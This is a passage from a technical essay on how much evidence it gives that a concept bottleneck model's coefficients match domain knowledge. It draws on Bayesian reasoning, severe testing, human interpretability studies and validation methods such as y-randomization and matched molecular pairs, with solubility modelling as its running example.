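
Here, a model is sound if each coefficient correctly describes how the target varies with the named concept while the model's other concepts stay fixed. Unsound models can also pass a comparison with domain knowledge, because coefficients can have the expected signs even when the concept scores are inaccurate, important concepts are missing, or a strong ridge penalty has pushed the model towards textbook associations. The more often unsound models pass, the less evidence passing provides that a model is sound.

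### From pass rates to odds

Bayes' theorem shows how much a passed test should change someone's mind:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sound model passes the check divided by the probability that an unsound one does.

Suppose a chemist writes down the expected signs of five coefficients before fitting a model. A sound model would match all five 90% of the time and miss at least one the other 10%, because of sampling error or mistakes in the chemist's expectations. Before seeing the result, the chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. The numbers here and in the next few paragraphs are invented.

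If an unsound model's signs were coin flips, all five would match with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The likelihood ratio would be 29, so agreement would raise the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 97%. Models with random concept scores, like those Schmalwasser and colleagues built, behave roughly this way.

But an unsound model may also pick up familiar associations from its data, labels or penalty. If each sign has a 90% chance of being right, all five match with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and the same five matching signs raise the probability that the model is sound from 50% to just 60%.

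Checking more signs adds evidence slowly if an unsound model also gets each sign right 90% of the time. A sound model that matches all five signs 90% of the time gets each one right about 98% of the time, so each further match multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.98/0.9, or about 1.09. About 40 matching signs would provide as much evidence as five did in the coin-flip case. This estimate assumes that the signs are independent, but a single fault, such as scores that all partly measure molecular size, can affect many coefficients at once.

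A mismatch is more informative than agreement. If the model gets at least one of the five signs wrong, the probability that it is sound falls from 50% to 20%, because sound models fail this check 10% of the time and unsound ones 41%. In the pneumonia project, the team learned more from the one rule about asthma that contradicted medical knowledge than from the sensible rules.

The unsound models may also be a mix of both kinds. If half have random signs and half inherit familiar associations, agreement raises the probability that a model is sound to 74%, and about 95% of the unsound models that pass are of the second kind. Checking for agreement is good at removing models that make no sense, but it leaves most of those whose faults look plausible.

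Nobody knows these pass rates for real CBMs. Kennedy treats the sign of an important variable's coefficient as a test of whether a regression is correctly specified. Kennedy notes that the test's power, its chance of detecting a faulty model, is hard to determine because a model can be faulty in so many ways.

### Why a direction is easy to predict

Psychologists discussed the same problem in the 1960s. Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, points out that most theories of personality and social behaviour predict only the direction of a difference or correlation. The true difference is almost never exactly zero, so with enough data, a false theory has about a 50-50 chance of having its prediction confirmed.

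*Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) gives an example of how common non-zero relationships are. Meehl and Lykken examined 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They found a statistically significant association in 91% of the pairs of variables. In a dataset of that size, a significant coefficient is expected, so only its direction remains to be tested.

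Meehl concludes from this that better measurements make theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology. A theory in physics predicts a number, and the range of acceptable results shrinks as measurements improve. In psychology, a false theory that predicts only the direction of an effect usually fails to reach significance when there is little data, but its chance of being confirmed approaches one half as precision improves.

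The General Solubility Equation predicts a slope of −1 on log P among molecules with the same melting point. If the standard error is 0.3, estimates between about −1.6 and −0.4 are compatible with this prediction. If the standard error is 0.03, the range narrows to between −1.06 and −0.94. A prediction only that the slope is negative is compatible with any negative estimate, however many molecules the chemist measures.

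Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow another example from Meehl. One theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of thirty, so success is much more impressive for the second theory. Predicting the signs of five coefficients excludes 31 of the 32 possible combinations but does not specify their sizes. The comparison of boron compounds with Hammett's theory was more demanding because the theory also predicted a linear relationship.

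### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2025) turns this intuition into a general requirement. She holds that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would have been unlikely to pass the test so well if it were false. Matching signs meet the first condition. In the coin-flip example, they also meet the second, since an unsound model fails 97% of the time. When unsound models inherit familiar associations, they fail only 41% of the time, so the test isn't severe.

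The same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Van Dongen and colleagues retell Mayo's example of a water plant with a possible fault in its cooling system. The average measured temperature is 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1. This is good evidence that the true temperature is above 150, because a true value of 150 would have produced a lower reading about 97% of the time. It is poor evidence that the temperature has reached 153, which would be an emergency for the ecosystem, because a true value of 153 would have produced a reading of 152 or lower only 16% of the time.

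An estimated coefficient of −0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 is good evidence that the true coefficient is negative, but poor evidence that it is below −0.6. It does not test whether the concept score measures the concept it is named after. Meehl describes a related mistake in psychology, where researchers tend to transfer their confidence in a statistical result to the theory behind it, even though the theory goes well beyond the result.

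Mayo also objects to relying on likelihood ratios, because they compare a claim with a rival that may be badly chosen. Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white, and its rival is that all swans are black. A single white swan rules out the rival, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first hypothesis is infinite. Yet one swan is hardly evidence that the figure is 90% instead of 30% or 60%. Comparing a CBM only with a coin-flip model has the same problem, because beating a very weak rival doesn't rule out more plausible ones.

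Van Dongen and colleagues use a similar swan example to argue, against Mayo, that the severity of a test always depends on the alternative hypotheses. One white swan is enough to reject "all swans are black", but rejecting "fewer than 80% of swans are white" takes a large sample. They therefore want researchers to compare a hypothesis with its most plausible competitors. For a CBM, these would include a model that has learned molecular size under another name, or one that reproduces textbook correlations without measuring the concepts properly.

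The two sides disagree more deeply about whether it matters how researchers arrived at a result. Mayo notes that a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio used as a test, is the same whether researchers chose the hypothesis beforehand or constructed it to fit the data. She considers this a serious flaw, because fitting hypotheses to the data makes false findings more likely. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that severity matters, but think it comes mainly from the specific predictions a hypothesis makes before the experiment.

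Treating the team's announcement of agreement as the evidence, rather than the signs alone, avoids part of this dispute. The probability of that announcement depends on how the team worked.

### How research practices make agreement easier

The table shows how three common practices would change the coin-flip example. The unsound model's signs are random in every row, so the team's practices cause all the loss of evidence.

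| What the team does | Sound model passes | Unsound model passes | 50% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes five expected signs before fitting | 90% | 3% | 97% |
| Tries up to ten versions of the model until five signs match | almost 100% | 27% | 79% |
| Chooses five concepts with matching signs from a list of ten | almost 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Finds reasons afterwards for four in five unexpected signs | 98% | 59% | 62% |

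The second row assumes that the versions' signs are independent. Real versions resemble each other, so the unsound model would pass less often than 27%. Even a small change in how a variable is defined can reverse a sign. Kennedy describes a study that tested whether bad weather depresses stock prices. When the researchers defined bad weather as complete cloud cover with humidity above 70%, the sign was the opposite of the one they expected. The sign reversed when they defined it as more than 80% cloud cover, or humidity outside 25% to 75%. Building a CBM involves similar choices, such as how to count rotatable bonds.

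Discussing only the largest coefficients can bias the check toward agreement, depending on when researchers choose the cutoff. If they decide in advance to discuss the top five, an unexpected sign among those five will count against the model. If they choose the cutoff after seeing the list, they can stop just before the first unexpected sign. The largest coefficients also often belong to the concepts with the strongest and best-known associations, which even a faulty model is likely to get right. A smaller coefficient can be more informative if a faulty model would probably get its sign wrong.

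Researchers also tend to look for errors only when a sign is unexpected. In another of Kennedy's examples, a regression across the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, infant mortality was higher where there were more doctors. The District has many doctors for reasons unrelated to infant health, and also has areas of extreme poverty. Leaving it out gave the expected sign, and Kennedy considers the omission justified because the District really is unusual. But if an unusual observation had produced the expected sign, the researchers would have had little reason to look for it, so errors that produce agreement are more likely to go unnoticed.

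Explanations that researchers come up with after seeing a result are the hardest to guard against, because they often sound convincing. Meehl gives the example of a link between a father's religion and how quickly his child can name colours. One explanation is that religion varies with social class, which affects vocabulary and the wish to please teachers. Another is that children from churches with more elaborate ceremonies might pay more attention to colour. According to Meehl, such explanations take only "a moderate amount of motivation-plus-ingenuity". A coefficient adds no evidence if the researcher could have explained either sign equally well, as with AutoMolCo's account of rotatable bonds.

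An explanation that comes after the result can still be true. For example, Fenogli and colleagues may be right that their boron compounds are soft acids. But the coefficient that suggested this explanation is not an independent test of it.

### When a language model supplies the knowledge

Language models can make the comparison circular even if no one selects the results. In AutoMolCo, a language model helps choose the concepts and estimates many of their values. Zhang and colleagues justify this design by describing language models as "extensive knowledge bases", but later report that the coefficients match domain knowledge "without requiring any human knowledge input into the model".

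No chemist had to list the concepts, but human knowledge entered through the language model's training texts. Chemists learn from much of the same literature, which is also the standard for judging the coefficients. Agreement could therefore mean that the data support the literature, or that the literature influenced both sides of the comparison.

The risk depends on what the language model does. If it only proposes concepts and a program such as RDKit calculates their values, the data can still contradict the expected signs. But most of the proposed concepts will have well-known associations, which even an unsound model can learn, and this makes the test easier to pass.

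Estimating the values is riskier. Suppose that a concept has no relationship with solubility in a set of molecules, but the literature says that soluble molecules score highly on it. Suppose also that the language model remembers which molecules are soluble and raises its estimate of the concept by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of solubility. With all variables standardised before this error, regressing solubility on the estimates gives a coefficient of

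0.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.4

The coefficient has the sign that the literature predicts, even though the real concept has no relationship with solubility in these molecules. More data would only make the false result more precise. Delaney's solubility data have been public since 2004, so a language model could well have been trained on them. Nobody has shown that this happened in AutoMolCo, but the agreement between its signs and the literature can't rule it out.

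Zhang and colleagues had human experts review the concepts and labels, which provides some independent check. They list the need for experts as a limitation and suggest developing automated evaluation. If a language model did this evaluation too, similar training texts would influence the concepts, their values and the assessment of the coefficients.

### When the unexpected sign is right

Some teams change the model until it agrees with domain knowledge, for example by editing the weights, constraining their signs or choosing the most plausible of several equally accurate models. This can be sensible if they know that the data are misleading, as the photographs of keyboards with cats were. But if a team corrects every unexpected sign, sound and unsound models will always agree with domain knowledge, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and agreement provides no evidence that the model is sound.

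The team also loses any real exceptions to the textbook. Suppose that the textbook gives the right sign for 95% of the coefficients in a field, and that a model gets 90% of the signs right, whether or not the textbook does. For a given coefficient, there are two ways to get an unexpected sign:

- The textbook is wrong and the model is right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%
- The textbook is right and the model is wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%

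About a third of the unexpected signs are therefore discoveries. If the model gets 99% of signs right, the share rises to 84%, so a team that automatically corrects unexpected signs loses more when its model is more accurate.

In the racehorse study, a surprising coefficient turned out to make sense. The coefficient on a mare's number of wins was negative, meaning that buyers paid less for a mare that had needed more wins to earn the same prize money. The researchers would have missed this if they had forced the coefficient to be positive. However, they explained the negative sign by interpreting the coefficient correctly rather than by confirming it in a new experiment.

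Kennedy also describes a study of public investment in US states. One method produced a negative estimate of the effect of public capital, such as roads, on a state's output, while several others produced the expected positive estimate. The researchers suggested that the first method measured the short-run response and the others the long-run one. An analyst who discarded the negative estimate as an error would have missed this possible explanation. Kennedy calls a wrong sign a "friendly message" that something in the data, the theory, the interpretation or the method needs another look.

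The solar eclipse of 1919, which Van Dongen and colleagues cite, is a clearer case of a measurement confirming a surprising effect. Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's general relativity predicted different amounts of bending for starlight passing the Sun, and Arthur Eddington's observations during the eclipse supported Einstein. A physicist who had adjusted the result to fit the accepted theory would have lost the discovery. Checking only the sign of the effect would also have missed it, since both theories have the light bending towards the Sun.

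### How people judge visible coefficients

The test's pass rates also depend on how well people judge the coefficients against their own knowledge. Three groups of researchers have run relevant studies, but none asked scientists to decide from a linear model's coefficients whether the model was sound.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

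They included an artificial apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. The table shows how seeing the model's coefficients affected people's corrections of this price. The effects are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
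| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrections smaller by 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrections smaller by 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two features only | Corrections smaller by 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartment | No significant difference |

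Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the strange combination of rooms because the coefficients overloaded them with information. The result of the warning fits this explanation. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs. Following the model would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

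The researchers themselves used the coefficients to choose the apartment with three bathrooms, because they could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Reading coefficients can therefore help someone who is looking for a fault, though it can also distract someone who is judging a particular case. The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. The researchers note that participants might have mistaken this for an error.

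The results show that visible coefficients don't automatically make people better at noticing mistakes. They don't show that a chemist would overlook a wrong sign, because the participants were laypeople who judged prices, not the model's agreement with established knowledge.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people with more technical experience. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person had a high income. The researchers had planted faults in the data and included other common problems. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the predictions jumped at that age. Only four participants noticed anything suspicious about this. Another saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it...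 makes sense." On average, the 11 participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and other people with machine-learning experience. About half saw real explanations of the income model, and the rest saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged versions were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of an explanation does matter. But they were about as likely as the others to consider the model ready for use, and few people in either group expressed suspicion about the data or the model. One person who saw a rearranged explanation listed a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and white race as signs of a high income,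 and concluded that this "makes actual sense".

This is direct evidence that people can explain a meaningless pattern after seeing it. More experienced participants gave the explanations and the model lower ratings, so expertise may offer some protection. Participants saw either curves from a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature or plots from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, rather than linear coefficients. Most of them misunderstood what the numbers in these plots meant. A single coefficient with a sign is easier to read, but people are still tempted to explain it.

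The experiment with keyboards and cats was more encouraging because 30 practitioners improved the models by deleting concepts that made no sense. They may have done better because they knew which concepts belonged to a keyboard and had to look for ones that did not, whereas almost any feature in the income study could plausibly be related to income.

The most recent of these studies, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), tested CBMs themselves. The researchers asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 others to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items. The model for each task used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, followed by a logistic regression. The researchers selected the items so that each model was right on eight of the ten, and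 randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support.

| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. On birds, only people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people without support, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the predicted class. People who saw the concepts were slightly more accurate than the model, which was right 80% of the time.

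Concepts helped people resist some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted class. This differs from the result for apartment prices, perhaps because people can check a concept against the email in front of them. A coefficient describes the whole model, so it is hard to check against a single example.

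About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. On the bird task, the others scored 86%, significantly higher than the 79% scored by people who saw only the predicted class. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the difference, because leaving out inactive participants made no such difference on the email task. The people who changed concepts were also slightly less convinced that the system could outperform a human novice.

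Participants saw which concepts the model had detected, but not the weight it gave each one. The study therefore tests whether concepts help people make individual decisions. It does not test whether experts can use coefficients to recognise an unsound model.

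## Tests that go beyond agreement

Many faulty models also have coefficients with the expected signs, so a better test is one that a faulty model would probably fail. Some of these tests need only the original data, while the most direct ones require new measurements.

### Expectations written down before fitting

Comparing a model's coefficients with domain knowledge is a harder test to pass if researchers record their expectations in advance. For each concept, they write down its unit, the other concepts in the model, the expected sign of its coefficient, a range for the coefficient's size, and the source of the expectation. The model fails if a coefficient's confidence interval lies entirely outside the expected range. The test is inconclusive if the interval is wide enough to cover both that range and zero.

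Without such a list, researchers often have more than one sign they could compare with theory. Kiralj and Ferreira (2010), in *Is your QSAR/QSPR descriptor real or trash?*, examined 227 descriptors in 50 published regression models. They compared the sign of each descriptor's correlation with the target and the sign of its regression coefficient, before and after splitting the data, and found that the signs very often changed. A researcher who waits until after seeing these signs to decide which one the theory predicts can usually report agreement.

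Checking that a coefficient falls within an expected range provides more evidence than checking its sign. Suppose that unsound solubility models have cLogP coefficients spread evenly between −2 and +0.2. About 91% of them have the expected negative sign, but only 27% fall within an expected range of −1.2 to −0.6. If 90% of sound models fall within that range, a coefficient in the range multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 3.3, while a negative sign multiplies them by 1.1 at most. These numbers are invented, but a range will help whenever the coefficients of unsound models vary more in size than in sign.

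Expectations written in advance don't protect against a concept score that measures the wrong thing. If leakage inflates a coefficient by a third, as in the bone-spur example, the coefficient could still fall within a wide expected range.

### New hospitals, later years and other molecules

A random split of one dataset produces test cases that closely resemble the training cases. A harder test uses data from another hospital, a later period or a different chemical family, none of it used to train the model, choose its concepts or adjust its settings. A large drop in accuracy on this data is evidence against the model.

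Pang, Ke and colleagues trained CBMs to sort white blood cells into five types using 11 concepts, such as the shape of the nucleus and the colour of the granules (*Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2024). They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and is 100 for a perfect model. The models scored above 99 on new images from the same collection, but one of them scored 66 and 54 on two collections made with other stains and devices.

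The drop may occur because the concept network scores concepts wrongly in unfamiliar images, or because the head's coefficients don't carry over to the new data. If experts label the concepts in the new data, researchers can give the head the true values. If its predictions are still poor, the head is probably at fault. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that correcting concept scores on medical images from new sources does not consistently improve predictions, which suggests that the concept network isn't always the only source of error.

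Good accuracy at a new site also doesn't show whether the relationships a model has learned are causal. The pneumonia model would have predicted accurately at any hospital that treated asthma patients as intensively as the first one did.

### Scrambled targets

Chemists who build QSARs routinely use y-randomization to check for chance results. They shuffle the measured results among the compounds, leaving each compound's descriptors unchanged, and repeat the whole modelling procedure. They do this many times. If the shuffled data produce fits nearly as good as the original, the original fit could be due to luck.

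Repeating the whole procedure is essential because selecting descriptors can produce a good fit by itself. With 25 compounds, one random descriptor explains about 4% of the variance on average, but the best of 50 unrelated random descriptors typically explains about 24%.

*y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) compares shuffling the response values with replacing the descriptors with random numbers. Random numbers produce better fits by chance, because real descriptors are correlated with each other and so provide fewer independent chances to fit the data. The paper recommends comparing a model with both, and some of the then-recent published equations it checked failed. Readers can run the random-number version even when a study doesn't publish its descriptor values.

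For a CBM, researchers have to shuffle the target before any step that uses it, including joint training. They can also count how often models trained on the shuffled data have the expected signs. This estimates how easily a model would pass their comparison by chance, accounting for any choices they make during the analysis. If they can find good chemical reasons for most of the coefficients in the shuffled models, their reasons for the real ones deserve little weight.

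Shuffling breaks every link between the concepts and the target, including the familiar associations that an unsound model can pick up. A model with leaky scores or a missing concept will therefore easily beat its shuffled versions, so passing this test rules out only chance.

### Data with known coefficients

Artificial data, like those used to study suppressors, can also test a whole modelling procedure. Researchers generate data from a rule they choose, run their usual procedure on it, and check whether it recovers the rule. If it gets the known signs wrong, it gives them no reason to trust the signs it finds in real data.

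*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides generators for such data. One generator draws cartoon robots, each defined by nine body parts. A logistic formula with known weights determines whether each of the 7,680 possible robots is a Glorp or a Drent. The table shows the accuracy of standard CBMs before and after the researchers replaced uncertain concept scores with the true values. An ordinary neural network reached 88%.

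| Concepts in the model | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from the training robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The second list was incomplete because the training robots had only six of the ten kinds of foot. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of robots with an unfamiliar foot and 92% of the others. Three more complex kinds of CBM, which can pass extra information from the image to the last stage, didn't beat the ordinary network on this list either.

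In the last three rows, using true concept values made the predictions less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the models' own concept scores to yes or no, which removed the exact probabilities but kept the same yes-or-no prediction for each concept. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the heads had been relying on information in the exact probabilities, which is called leakage.

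In another experiment, overall label accuracy was a poor guide to how much corrections helped. A language model and a simulated expert each corrected concepts with about 80% accuracy, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

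Tests on artificial data can't rule out faults in a real dataset that the generator doesn't reproduce. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding from artificial data to hold for a real task that shares the mechanism behind the finding. Scientists can make the test more like their own problem by keeping their real concept scores and generating only the target, which preserves the correlations among the concepts.

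### Changing the concept in the world

Editing a concept score inside a model, as Koh and colleagues did, does not test that concept's coefficient, because the prediction always changes by the coefficient times the size of the edit. This would be true even if the coefficient had been fitted to shuffled data.

With images, researchers can change the picture instead. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests for CBMs, includes synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute replaces another. It measures whether a model detects the new attribute and whether it stops reporting the old one. A model that still reports the old attribute may be inferring it from the rest of the bird. Across their tests, Alshami and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on both concepts and classes can still have leakage and concept scores that depend on the wrong part of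 the image. Swapping attributes tests the concept scores but not the coefficients, since a bird with another species' breast has no correct species to predict.

Chemists can change the molecule itself. A matched molecular pair consists of two compounds that differ by one small structural change, such as a methyl group in place of a hydrogen atom. Measuring both compounds gives the actual effect of the change, while the model implies

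change in log S = w₁ × (change in c₁) + … + w_K × (change in c_K)

The intercept cancels out. If effects are additive, the effect of any missing concept with the same value in both molecules also cancels out.

Ritchie, Macdonald and Pickett (2015), in *Insights into the impact of N- and O-methylation on aqueous solubility*, analysed thousands of pairs of compounds from the drug company GSK. The table compares their averages with the changes that Delaney's equation implies. The calculation replaces cLogP with the measured change in log D, which is related to log P but taken at a fixed acidity. It also includes the 14 daltons that each structural change adds and the rotatable bond added by going from methyl to ethyl. It ignores aromatic proportion, which would contribute only about 0.01.

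| Structural change | Change in log D | Implied change in log S | Measured change in log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl to ethyl, all compounds | +0.57 | −0.38 | −0.12 |
| Methyl added to nitrogen, aromatic sulfonamides | +1.11 | −0.79 | −0.42 |
| Methyl added to nitrogen, cyclic amides | +0.71 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| Methyl added to nitrogen, acyclic amides | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.28 |
| Methyl added to nitrogen, fully aromatic amides | −0.42 | +0.18 | +0.39 |

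The equation puts the five changes in nearly the right order, but every measured value is 0.2 to 0.5 higher than the equation implies. For acyclic amides, it gets the direction wrong. Part of the gap may come from the measurements, because GSK's method gives a compound one hour to settle and can't register more than 0.5 millimoles per litre, which compresses differences between soluble compounds.

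The amides also show how a pair can distinguish a bad coefficient from a bad concept score. Adding a methyl group removes a polar N–H group and should make a molecule oilier, yet fully aromatic amides became less oily. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the methyl group twists the flat molecule. In a computer model of one such amide, the polar surface exposed to water grew from 39.6 to 52.9 square ångströms. Delaney's equation predicts the right direction for these compounds when given measured oiliness, but it normally uses calculated oiliness (cLogP). In an earlier study of 142 amide pairs, cLogP rose by 0.31 on average, which implies a change in log S of −0.28, but measured log S rose by 0.64. In such cases, the equation's negative coefficient for oiliness may be sound and the error may be in the calculated oiliness.

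The changes for fully aromatic amides vary widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.86, so roughly a third of these pairs probably lost solubility. Ritchie and colleagues warn that changes smaller than 0.25 may not matter, given the measurement error.

Adding a methyl group to a molecule changes its weight, oiliness and shape together, so comparing the pair of molecules tests the model's weighted sum of concepts, not a single coefficient. To test a single coefficient, chemists need many pairs in which the concepts change in different combinations. They can then regress the differences in solubility on the differences in the concepts.

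### Models with knowledge built in

Some modellers use domain knowledge to shape the model instead of testing it. The simplest way is a sign constraint, which might require a coefficient to be zero or positive. If the data favour a negative value, the fitted coefficient is then usually zero. For a nonlinear head, the equivalent is a monotonicity constraint, which prevents the prediction from falling when the concept rises and the others stay the same.

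Expert rules can also constrain a model's output. Konstantinov and Utkin (2024), in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, have a network assign probabilities to every combination of concepts and target. They fix the probability of forbidden combinations at zero, so the output can't break the rules, whatever the training data contain. Their example has two woodpecker species, two head colours and three bill shapes, which make 12 combinations. One rule removes two of these by requiring that any bird with a red head and either of two specified bill shapes be a red-headed woodpecker.

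Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built both the concepts and their expected signs into a system called KnoBo. GPT-4 reads passages from medical articles and turns them into 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows hazy patches in the lung. Networks learn to answer the questions from images, using labels that a language model extracts from written reports. A language model also chooses an expected sign, s, for each weight w in the linear head, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Training then adds a penalty, averaged over all weights:

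|tanh(w) − s|

The tanh function maps the weight to a value between −1 and 1. If the expected sign is positive, the penalty is 0.24 for a weight of +1 and 1.76 for a weight of −1. The penalty for a weight of zero is 1 whichever sign is expected, so it pushes even an irrelevant concept towards its expected sign.

To test KnoBo, Yang and colleagues built ten datasets, each with a misleading pattern. In one, all training X-rays of one lung condition came from one sex, and all those of another condition came from the other sex. The test images reversed this. Other datasets used age, race, skin colour or hospital instead of sex. The table shows average accuracy. In the first two columns for each kind of image, guessing would score 50%. "Ordinary" refers to ten further datasets without a planted pattern.

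| Model | X-rays: same pattern | X-rays: reversed | X-rays: ordinary | Skin: same pattern | Skin: reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Network taught the concepts, no concept layer | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 78.1 |

KnoBo's 71.9 is the average of its five results, although the paper's summary gives 70.5. The standard network scored far below guessing on the reversed X-rays because it had learned to recognise the patient group. KnoBo did much better, but 58.8% is still poor. Most of the gain on X-rays also appears in the second row, so it came from teaching the network the concepts and not from the bottleneck or the signs. On skin lesions, KnoBo's advantage over the second model came largely from one dataset, where the hospital was a misleading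 cue and KnoBo scored 77.5% against the second model's 27.9%.

When Yang and colleagues removed the sign penalty, the average score across the misleading and ordinary datasets fell from 73.7 to 71.7 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 78.1 on skin lesions. They report that the penalty consistently helped on reversed data. KnoBo was more robust than the standard network but scored seven to ten points lower on familiar data.

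Pang and colleagues also found modest gains. They asked a pathologist to rate how important each concept was for each type of blood cell, then trained the model to give the concepts similar importance. The F1 scores on the two unfamiliar collections rose from 66.3 to 70.5 and from 54.5 to 58.4. A control with random ratings scored 67.4 and 52.7, so the content of the knowledge seems to matter, although the margins of error are wide with only three training runs per model. Their supplementary materials show that weighting the pathologist's ratings too heavily can lower the scores. With five times the weight, the second score dropped to 34.0.

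*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the guideline that radiologists follow when describing breast images. A language model wrote reports based on the guideline, and an image network learned from them. This raised the network's AUC from 93.6 to 94.2 on ultrasound images and from 83.2 to 84.0 on mammograms. Another language model, with the guideline in its instructions, then explains each diagnosis. The network makes the diagnosis directly from image features, so agreement between these explanations and the guideline is no evidence about the diagnosis.

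Constraining a coefficient's sign to match domain knowledge can help a model generalise, especially when the data are scarce or misleading, but the sign's agreement with that knowledge no longer counts as evidence because the constraint guarantees it.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) illustrates the problem with testing a model against the same knowledge used to build it. A radiologist rated the link between each of 11 findings and each of six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent. Rafferty and colleagues used these ratings both to decide which links the model could contain and to grade its agreement with expert knowledge. The average weight on absent links was exactly zero because the model could not contain those links.

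The comparison model, which could learn any link, is more informative. Its average weights were 0.58 for strong links, 0.31 for weak ones and 0.09 for absent ones, an order that could have come out differently. It also learned a weight of 0.46 between a collapsed lung and an "unremarkable" X-ray, a fault that the constrained model could not have revealed. The constrained model predicted better on test images from the same data source, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.763.

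A wrong constraint may not show up in a model's accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight for whether a robot has knees to be zero or positive, although the true weight was negative. A modeller could plausibly have made this choice, since both types of robot can have knees. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On new robots, the constrained model was more accurate at first, because the concept network's predictions about knees were no better than chance and the constraint stopped them from affecting the head's output. With all the concepts corrected, the unconstrained model gained about eight points and the constrained one only one or two, which left the unconstrained model ahead.

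Modellers can fit the linear head twice, once with constraints and once without. They can then compare the unconstrained coefficients with domain knowledge, and use the constrained version for predictions if it does better on new sites.

### A solubility model from labels to laboratory

Suppose a company has measured the solubility of 1,000 compounds. It has built a CBM that estimates the four properties in Delaney's equation from a molecule's structure and combines them in a linear head. The chemists want to know whether they can use the coefficients to design more soluble compounds.

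The chemists check the concept scores first. They compare the scores for molecular weight, rotatable bonds and aromatic proportion with values computed by RDKit, and the oiliness score with measured log P for 100 compounds. They also check whether the errors rise or fall with the other properties. If the errors in the oiliness score grow with molecular weight, nobody should interpret the coefficient for oiliness or weight yet. To correct the first three scores, the chemists can use the computed values and refit the head. For oiliness, they need a better estimate or more measurements.

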